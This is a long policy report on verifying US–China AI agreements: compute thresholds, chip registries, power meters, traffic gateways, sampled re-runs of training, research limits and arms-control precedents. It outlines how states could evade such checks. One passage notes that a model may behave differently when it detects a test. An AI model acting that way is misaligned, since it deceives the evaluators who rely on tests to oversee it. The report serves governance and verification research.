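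Inspections might have solved that problem. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and British and French officials thought this had worked. But Britain wouldn't accept inspections at home because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government was worried about what France, a friendly country, would see. France relied on Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany, and would have had less reason to believe that promise if it knew how low the stocks were.

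The contrast between ships and other forces supports the theory well, because the same governments made both decisions in the same period. However, battleships were also extremely expensive, which gave governments another reason to start with them. Germany and Japan also later abandoned the naval agreements, even though these were easy to monitor.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough to check the limits without inspectors.

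The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites couldn't keep track of. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same freedom at American sites. In the second round, from 1985, the United States proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

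The INF talks come closest to an experiment, because the same two states negotiated over the same missiles twice. But Mikhail Gorbachev took power between the two negotiations, in 1985, and his Politburo concluded that the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Politburo may also have wanted a treaty more than its predecessors had, so better inspection methods can't fully explain the agreement.

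Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. States also refuse limits because they expect to win, so the figure indicates how much was at stake but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the success of SALT I differently. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but it couldn't easily tell the space programme from the missile programme, because both used the same rockets and launch facilities. By the early 1970s the missiles had moved into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. Better satellites and clearer differences between the two programmes could both have helped. The explanation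 based on clearer differences is more worrying for AI, because a sharper photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing.

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to predict how severe the trade-off will be. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more uses it has, the more an inspector will learn about things the agreement doesn't cover.

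Vaynman and Volpe apply these ideas to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. The two cases that were easy to distinguish and had few uses, long-range rockets after 1970 and early space technology, both led to agreements. Five were hard to distinguish and had many uses, a combination they call the "dead zone". Only one of these, biotechnology, led to a treaty, which still has no standing system of verification. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but has few uses, so states could accept inspections without revealing much about their other forces.

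The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe assigned the categories themselves, and the most and least favourable groups contain few cases. They also left out components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors, so applying their scheme to AI chips and models means extending it.

| Technology | Can an outsider tell permitted from prohibited uses? | What else might an inspector learn? |
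|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Usually | Little beyond nuclear forces |
| Biotechnology | Rarely | Industrial processes and research |
| AI training clusters | The building is conspicuous, but its workload is hidden | Commercial, intelligence and military computing |
| Small military AI devices | Rarely | How the weapon works and how to defeat it |
| Model weights | Almost never | The model itself |

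Vaynman and Volpe place missiles in silos in the most favourable group. A silo is fixed in place, has no civilian use and does not look like a space-launch site. Biotechnology is in the dead zone because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain valuable trade secrets.

Training clusters fall between the two. They are hard to hide, but a prohibited training run can look much like permitted work from the outside. The same cluster may also serve a bank one week and an intelligence agency the next.

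How easily an outsider can tell permitted uses of a cluster from prohibited ones depends on what the agreement prohibits. Vaynman and Volpe expect international control of AI to fail because military AI will look like civilian AI. A limit on all training runs above a certain size would avoid that problem, since inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was for, but it would also restrict useful civilian work. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, to make any violation easy to spot, but that the economic cost might have been too high.

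Small military AI devices belong in the dead zone. A drone that chooses its own targets may look identical to one that a pilot steers, and a software update can turn one into the other. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the software and might learn how to fool it.

Model weights are especially hard to monitor because they fit on a portable drive and people can use the same file to write advertisements or plan a cyberattack. An inspector who could study a secret model freely could also copy it. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone can already copy them.

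### A duty to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the trade-off to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on specified chips, and let it be monitored. National laws would make laboratories, cloud companies and data centres keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

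The agreement would give each state warning of the other's progress without requiring either to slow down. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expected a short lead to become permanent and each feared having to respond to a surprise at great expense. He accepts that a state expecting a decisive victory would refuse.

The table below pairs information a monitor might want for checking the declarations with the kinds of secret it could expose. Daley names both, but the pairings are this report's suggestions.

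| What the monitor would want | What it would help to check | What else it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Number, type and location of chips | Whether a state could carry out a run above the threshold | How much compute the state could mobilise in a crisis |
| How the chips connect to one another | Whether they could work together on one run | Bottlenecks that a rival could exploit |
| How heavily the chips work, and when they fail | Whether the declared amount of compute is plausible | Spare capacity and reliability |
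| Traffic between and within sites | Whether several sites are sharing a run | Which sites support national-security work |
| The training workload | Whether the chips are training a model, and how large the run is | The laboratory's methods |
| Dates of declarations and routine reports | Whether the state declared each run in time | The pace of experiments and the likely date of the next model |

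Even very limited reports can reveal a lot over time. Suppose a laboratory's hardware reports only whether a large training run is under way, once a week. After a year, the reports show how long runs last and how long the laboratory waits between them. A rival could combine this with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when the next model will appear. It could also keep the reports and analyse them again later with better tools.

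*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) explains why AI makes monitoring more likely to expose a state's secrets. AI can help a state find missiles in satellite photographs it already has, without any new access to its rival, which makes agreements that don't need inspections easier to reach. But when inspections are necessary, the inspected state no longer knows which details are safe to show, because software might extract something important from an apparently harmless measurement. AI can also help a cheating state produce false images and design decoys that fool its rival's software.

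Daley describes what could follow as a feedback loop:

1. Better analysis helps the monitor detect violations, but also helps it discover secrets.
2. The inspected state assumes the worst and provides less information.
3. The monitor becomes less certain that the other state is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement at home use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof, much as the number of inspections divided Washington and Moscow in their 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban.
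5. The monitor asks for more access, which gives the inspected state more reason to fear spying.

Better technology could therefore make agreement harder. The history of arms control makes this argument plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on an AI agreement. Better analysis might also make agreement easier by letting a monitor reach the detection rate it needs with much less information, which would leave fewer secrets at risk. Whether AI helps or hurts depends on whether it improves the monitor's ability to detect violations faster than its ability to infer other things from the same data.

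Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, a property he calls filterability. The inspected state must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore other information. Narrow instruments may help, such as the power meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which can detect hidden training from outside the chips. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but that nobody knows whether this would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. No such system can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

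Vaynman calls a similar property "demonstrable control". A state can choose where a fixed camera points and how much detail it records, but it can't check what a human inspector remembers. Even the designers of an AI tool may not fully understand how it reaches its conclusions. The monitoring state could try to prove that its tool is harmless by revealing how it works, but that might expose its own technology.

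A neutral organisation could reduce the problem by receiving the information and reporting only whether each state had complied. Both states would have to believe that it would report violations honestly and that neither could spy through it. The second is harder to believe because the CIA used inspections in Iraq to spy.

Vaynman suggests that rivals could build monitoring tools together from the start, so that both understand what the tools can do. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as an example of American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear verification. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants rivals to design AI verification jointly. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, she argues that checks must be continuous because developers update models rapidly and a model may behave differently when it detects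 a test. But continuous checks would also give a rival a steady supply of information to analyse.

### Objections to applying the trade-off to AI

States can monitor one another from space without permission, which avoids the trade-off. Arms-control treaties have protected this kind of monitoring since SALT I, and states could agree not to hide their data centres from satellites. They could also track spending. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that training a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million if the developer had to scatter the work to avoid detection. Intelligence agencies might well notice a smuggler spending that much, but they would find it harder to notice a government doing so in a country whose companies already spend billions on AI hardware.

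The objection therefore holds for the construction of large new data centres, but not for what goes on inside them. It is weaker still for limits on AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that such research is hard to detect because it needs relatively few chips.

One might also argue that the secrets in a data centre are mostly commercial, and that states protect these less fiercely than military ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 supports this view. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets and pressed for limits on inspections, but states still agreed to inspections of these companies. Coe and Vaynman would also expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites in a country where the press already reports much of what inspectors might see.

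That argument is fairly convincing for a data centre that serves only ordinary businesses, but less so for a frontier laboratory, whose training methods are both a trade secret and a possible source of military power. For example, an inspector studying how Anthropic trained Mythos would have learned about a tool that the NSA was already using.

States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, non-nuclear states let international inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use these inspections for industrial espionage. But they saw that inspectors could show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack.

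These examples show that rivals sometimes accept inspections, which is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's theory. It implies that states will accept them where inspectors can learn little beyond what they are there to check. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran fits this pattern. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

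States could try to create similar conditions for AI by keeping large training runs in dedicated data centres, away from military and intelligence work. Inspectors could then count chips and measure electricity without seeing much else. Moving the work would be expensive, and the laboratory's methods would still need protection. The precedents help less if inspectors have to judge the model itself. INF Treaty inspectors could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI system will cause harm.

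Others, such as Dodge and Hochberg, worry more about Chinese cheating than about exposure. An analysis from their publisher, NIPP, compares such cheating with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a state's intentions matter little as long as its rival can detect cheating quickly enough. The Versailles example partly supports them, since the British began to worry about German compliance as the Allies withdrew the inspectors in the 1920s. Expecting China to cheat is therefore a reason to demand closer monitoring, which worsens the trade-off.

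NIPP's other objection, that AI is too general to count and cap like a weapon, is stronger. It fits Vaynman and Volpe's description of the dead zone and applies to most uses of AI, though less to the chips in a large training cluster. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states can't verify limits on a technology, they should regulate how others use it. An agreement not to attack hospitals with AI, for example, wouldn't require inspecting models, but the other side could respond only after an attack.

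## Verifying limits on computing power

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements begin with compute. Chips are easier to count than algorithms or data, and inspectors can check a limit on training without judging what a model is for.

*Verification for International AI Governance* adds that developers will need hardware even if AI methods or the prices of other inputs change. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, set a compute threshold for reporting, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

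Suppose states A and B agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and that each will declare all its AI chips. A has to find out whether B has declared all its chips and what B uses them for. B will cooperate only if A can do this without learning B's secrets.

### How quickly a run reaches the limit

Take 100,000 chips that each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly an H100's peak with 16-bit numbers. (With 8-bit numbers the peak is twice as high.) At 40 per cent of that peak:

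100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days. The table gives the time for other limits and numbers of chips.

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
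| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

If B used 100,000 chips for a prohibited run, A would have about four weeks to notice it, so inspectors who came every three months could miss it entirely. At a site with 10,000 chips, they would visit three times before the same run finished.

B could also split the work among ten linked sites with 10,000 chips each, which would take 29 days, or somewhat longer because the links slow them down. A therefore has to add up the work done at different sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, since several groups of about 5,000 chips could work together on a large run.

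A lower limit on training compute is harder to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which specify a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A violator would need a huge data centre or a great deal of time to exceed the highest ceiling, but only 1,000 chips for a month to exceed the lowest.

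### Finding the chips

A large data centre is hard to hide because of its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, all of which becomes heat. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

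Smaller sites look ordinary. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. These sites are also hard to identify in infrared images or from aircraft, and aircraft need permission to fly over B's territory.

Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load day and night, as data centres do. The records also belong to B's power companies, so A can see them only if B agrees.

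A state could instead track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret buildings because few companies make the parts. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory used with them. Under a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each new chip, and every later owner would report where it went. Inspectors would compare the registry with the chips they found in data centres, and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips.

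A registry works best for chips not yet made. For existing chips, A would have to rely on B's declaration and on sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the data centres it has identified, all large, hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips in one place could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, but the unaccounted-for chips are presumably scattered among many owners.

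The registry would also have to include chips made in China. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track, so China would have to open its chip factories to foreigners.

Chips could also report their location. In one method, a chip answers a message from a server whose position A knows, and signs the answer with a secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A learns roughly where the chip is without anyone entering the building. But the answer would prove nothing if B extracted the key from the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection before states can rely on this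 method.

In-person inspections don't need new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

The people who build and run secret sites may be the best source of information about them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for their families. It cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. However, informants in that programme mostly report companies, and reporting a secret project run by one's own government would be much riskier. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

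Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that open sources can find most sites with 10,000 chips or more if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, they can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 10,000 chips would take 290 days to reach the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 100,000 would take 29 days. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on one small study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

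### Checking what declared chips do

Once A knows where B's chips are, it can audit how their time is used. At the rate assumed above, a prohibited run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use about 8 per cent of them. B therefore has to account for more than 92 per cent of the site's time to show that too little was left for such a run.

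The more chips a state has, the smaller the gap that A can tolerate. With a million chips, one prohibited run would take only 0.8 per cent of the year. Auditors of AI companies have a similar problem, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls completeness. They have to know that the company hasn't left out anything that would change their conclusion.

A has several ways to check B's account.

| Method | What goes in | What A gets | What A has to trust |
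|---|---|---|---|
| Operating records | B's log of each job, with the chips and hours it used | A total to compare with the site's capacity | B, unless another method confirms the log |
| Attestation | A chip's measurements of its own software and activity | A signed statement of what the chip ran | The chip, its secret key, and the companies that designed and made it |
| Power meter | The electricity that reaches the chips | A rough ceiling on the work they did | The meter |
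| Network tap | Data passing through the cables | Fingerprints of the data to compare with B's declarations | The tap, and the absence of other connections |
| Re-running samples | Saved weights, training data and code | A match or a mismatch | The computers that repeat the work |

Re-running is the most direct way to test a declaration. It would work roughly like this:

1. During training, B regularly saves the model's weights and sends A a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each saved version and of the data and code. A can't reconstruct the contents from a fingerprint, but B can't change them later without A noticing.
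2. After the run, A picks some segments at random.
3. B takes the saved weights, data and code for those segments to a data centre that both states have checked.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints, repeat the training and compare the result with the next saved version.
5. A learns only whether they match.

A doesn't have to repeat much. If B has falsified a share *p* of its records and A checks *k* of them at random, the chance that A finds at least one false record is:

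1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. An auditor who checks 3,200 records has a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. If B had falsified 8 per cent of its records, 36 checks would give A a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A joint data centre with 1,000 chips would need about a month to repeat 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 10²⁴ operations.

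But re-running the declared work shows only that it was genuine. B could declare that work honestly and run something undeclared in the remaining time, so A also needs a way to limit undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, recognising code and data designed to mislead the check.

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could use a power meter to help limit hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, using Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and assuming that the operator was trying to cheat. With a perfect meter alone, they couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 per cent because a chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) If the verifier could also re-run the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions,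 the figure fell to as little as 5.9 per cent.

Hidden work that uses 5.9 per cent of a large site's computing power may still be too much. At full speed, 100,000 chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and 5.9 per cent of this is 1.9 × 10²⁶, nearly twice the limit. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same share would be well below the limit. These figures are upper bounds, so a real cheat might manage less, and newer chips may behave differently.

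Attestation could leave a smaller margin of error because the chip itself records what it runs, but it also requires the most trust. B would have to believe that an American chip wasn't passing B's secrets to Washington, and A would have to believe statements signed by a Huawei chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review of ways to verify how a chip was designed and made, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

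Scher and Thiergart suggest physically preventing chips from joining a large training run. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a model for users mostly send text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve users, but they couldn't train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors wouldn't have to see any code, and the method needs only small changes to existing technology. But it suits only data centres that don't need to do large-scale training, and improvements in training over slow connections would make it less effective.

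### Protecting the inspected side's secrets

A joint data centre protects both states' secrets only if neither state can secretly read what passes through it. Both would have to inspect the building, the chips and the software, and then guard them against each other. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The centre would also be a tempting target, because it would hold parts of both states' best models.

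Cryptography might let a verifier check an operator's work without receiving the model files. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to a fingerprint of the model and of each step in producing an answer. The verifier picks a few positions in these records, and the operator reveals only the numbers at those positions, with a proof that they come from the original records. Each check therefore discloses a small part of the model.

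A zero-knowledge proof could avoid even that, because it lets the verifier confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the data behind it. But these proofs are slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports on VeriLoRA, a system that proves each step in fine-tuning a model of 3 to 13 billion weights. On one A100, a proof took 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself. At that rate, proving every step of a 29-day run on the same chips would take about 80 years.

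Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that watches the traffic at the edge of the data centre instead. B could still run undeclared work inside, but would have trouble getting the results out. The gateway works as follows:

1. A and B each commit to random numbers before revealing them, then combine them, so neither can choose the result.
2. The gateway uses the combined numbers to overwrite the parts of each data packet that might carry a hidden message. It then sends the packets on at fixed intervals, so that their timing can't carry one either.
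3. A processor makes fingerprints of the packets' contents and sends only these to A.
4. Passive splitters in the optical cables give each state its own copy of the signals. B can check that A receives nothing but fingerprints, and A can check that B hasn't altered them.
5. Later, A picks some fingerprints, and B sends the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

Each state could use its own processor and watch the other's, so the two wouldn't have to agree on a single processor that both trust. They would still have to trust the splitters, which are simple optical parts, and make sure the data centre had no other outside connection. The design doesn't try to solve the separate problem of the secure facility in the last step.

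So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other engineers have built traffic filters that work that fast. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

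The models' answers are the greater weakness. A model can give slightly different answers to the same question because chips round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that this gives an operator plausible deniability when a re-run doesn't match. If A tolerates small mismatches, B may be able to hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under three days.

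Making the results exactly repeatable would close most of that gap. In 2026, DeepSeek published software that does this for its V4 model, reportedly with little loss of speed. The company may have had other reasons for publishing it, but American and Chinese inspectors could use the software to check each other's data centres.

Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that tools like these could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. The evidence so far covers only separate parts of the problem, including the six limited tasks that Daley mentions.

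### How the main designs differ

| Design | Main components | What it assumes | How soon it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) | Narrow-purpose devices in data centres and a jointly verified data centre | Developers can train efficiently across many small sites, and armies and spies use the same technology | Within five years of serious effort |
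| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Six largely independent layers: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Violations involve thousands of chips for several months | Personnel methods soon; technical methods after substantial research |
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Physical inspections, chip tracking and checks on declared work | Governments strongly want an agreement and give inspectors wide access | Inspections at once; one type of guard device in under two years, with testing |
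| Cankaya and colleagues (2026) | A gateway on every link to the outside | Guards can rule out any other link | A demonstration within months; no date for large-scale use |

The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately plans for difficult conditions, in which training spreads across small sites, efficiency improves rapidly and a treaty covers secret military uses. It estimates that, under those conditions, states couldn't verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort, and that verification of AI weapons would remain limited even then.

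Scher and Thiergart's approach could start sooner than the Oxford report's because it relies more on people. They think wider access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who can enter the building and examine the cables doesn't need a chip that reports on itself. But wide access is what a state that fears spying is least likely to grant, so their approach needs more political goodwill than the Oxford report's.

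FlexHEG, one of Scher and Thiergart's proposed devices, would need less access once installed. It is a secure processor attached to an AI chip inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with B's declaration or control which other chips the AI chip could exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

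Baker and colleagues want several methods because any one of them might fail. If each of their six layers independently had an even chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But a secret data centre would have no taps or sensors, so those two layers would fail together, and the other four would all miss it one time in 16. The benefit of multiple layers therefore depends on how well states can find hidden chips. Baker and colleagues say that the technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

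Amodei has warned of a possible disaster within 6 to 12 months, and none of the technical designs would be ready for a full agreement by then. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) therefore concentrates on equipment that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. The working paper also proposes that developers send an independent body a fingerprint of every saved version of a model, without revealing the model. Inspectors could start collecting fingerprints before anyone had built a secure place to check them, so that a government couldn't later invent a more innocent history for a model.

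No state has yet tried to defeat any of these designs in a realistic test. The results for power meters are worth taking seriously because Kimpson and colleagues assumed an operator determined to cheat, and the meter performed much worse than it would have with an honest one. Other methods may also perform worse when someone tries to defeat them.

### What a training limit misses

Efficiency gains weaken a fixed limit on compute, as they weaken a chip ban. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later. A site with 1,000 chips, too small to stand out in satellite images, could do that much computation in three and a half months.

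The parties could lower the limit each year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor smaller sites and more ordinary businesses. One 2025 draft agreement would require monitoring of any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think that under such a low limit, states could still track new chips and monitor known ones, at greater cost, but couldn't reliably find hidden ones.

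A growing stock of chips also makes a pause harder to sustain, even if nobody breaks the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that compute doubles every six months while two countries stop developing stronger models. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, because it would have many more chips. With the paper's illustrative numbers, both countries find the pause worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the pause impossible from the start. If the agreement also capped the number of chips, the time needed to catch up would shrink more slowly.

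A limit on training also does not cover the compute used to run a finished model. Since 2024, developers have made models considerably better at mathematics and programming by letting them reason for longer before they answer. They have also put more compute into the later stages of training. A state could stay below 10²⁶ FLOP in the main training run and still improve its models in both ways. The draft agreement with the 16-chip threshold sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on later training.

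Inspectors would find it much harder to control how people run models than how they train them. Every business that uses AI runs a model, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary activity on a very large scale. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a few well-guarded, closely monitored data centres, but this can't work if anyone can download the weights.

States could instead limit what a model can do, however much compute went into it. Each state would then need to test its rival's models. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode, called confidential computing, that could run these tests without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the model's owner. The tester would also have to confirm that its rival had supplied its real model and not a weaker one. Even if engineers solved both problems, the tests might miss dangerous abilities. MIRI says that in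 2026 models are still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### Limits on research

If better methods can defeat a limit on compute, states that want a lasting halt may restrict the research that produces those methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines how they could verify such restrictions. It cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No one knows how to find every group of chips that small.

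Researchers need more compute to find out whether an idea works on a large scale, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in bigger ones. Expertise is also scarce. The paper estimates that at most tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so inspectors would have a manageable list. It also guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. This figure, which the paper calls speculative, is of little help in predicting what would happen if a government ordered the research itself.

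The paper lists 28 measures in four groups:

- Eight are for finding secret projects, including whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and intelligence work.
- Twelve apply to laboratories that have declared themselves. They include resident auditors, records that inspectors can request, and AI programs that read a laboratory's code and report only possible violations.
- Five monitor what declared chips are doing, for example by checking a large training run for unfamiliar methods.
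- Three try to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

Some of these verification methods have good precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever done so. Governments could set up whistleblower schemes and interviews fairly quickly, but most methods for monitoring chips would need years of development.

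Checking large runs for unfamiliar methods is one of the more promising ideas because inspectors don't have to find the secret research. If a state invented a better method in a hidden laboratory and then tried it in its largest declared data centre, the method would show up in the code. The state could still use the method on chips that its rival didn't know about.

These measures would also give governments considerable power over scientists. The paper considers software that records what researchers do on their computers, as well as lie detectors, though it notes that these are unreliable. It also notes that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A country that already watches its scientists closely might accept these measures more easily than one whose courts protect privacy and free speech.

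Automating AI research could make a ban on it much harder to monitor. While people do the research, inspectors can interview them, and one of them may report a secret project. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project will need chips and a capable model but hardly any staff. Finding hidden data centres is already the hardest part of verifying a limit on compute, and such centres would then also be the main way to break a ban on research.

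## How much certainty is enough, and what follows a breach

No monitoring system catches every violation. Two governments negotiating a limit on AI therefore have to decide how much cheating each could miss and still be safe, and what each would do if it caught the other. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for five years about how much uncertainty to accept in monitoring underground nuclear tests before giving up in 1963.

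### Three inspections or seven

From late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Underground tests caused the most trouble in the talks. A deeply buried explosion releases no radioactive debris, so the only sign of it from far away is a tremor, which seismologists couldn't always distinguish from an earthquake.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that scientists from both sides had data from only one underground nuclear test when they met in Geneva in 1958. They recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of disturbances as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 of these unidentified disturbances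 a year, and American experts expected about 100.

The American estimates soon became more pessimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated that a tester could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity. He thought this could make the signal up to 300 times weaker, while a government panel estimated about 10 times. Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said nobody had proved it would work in practice. Their government also asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break one.

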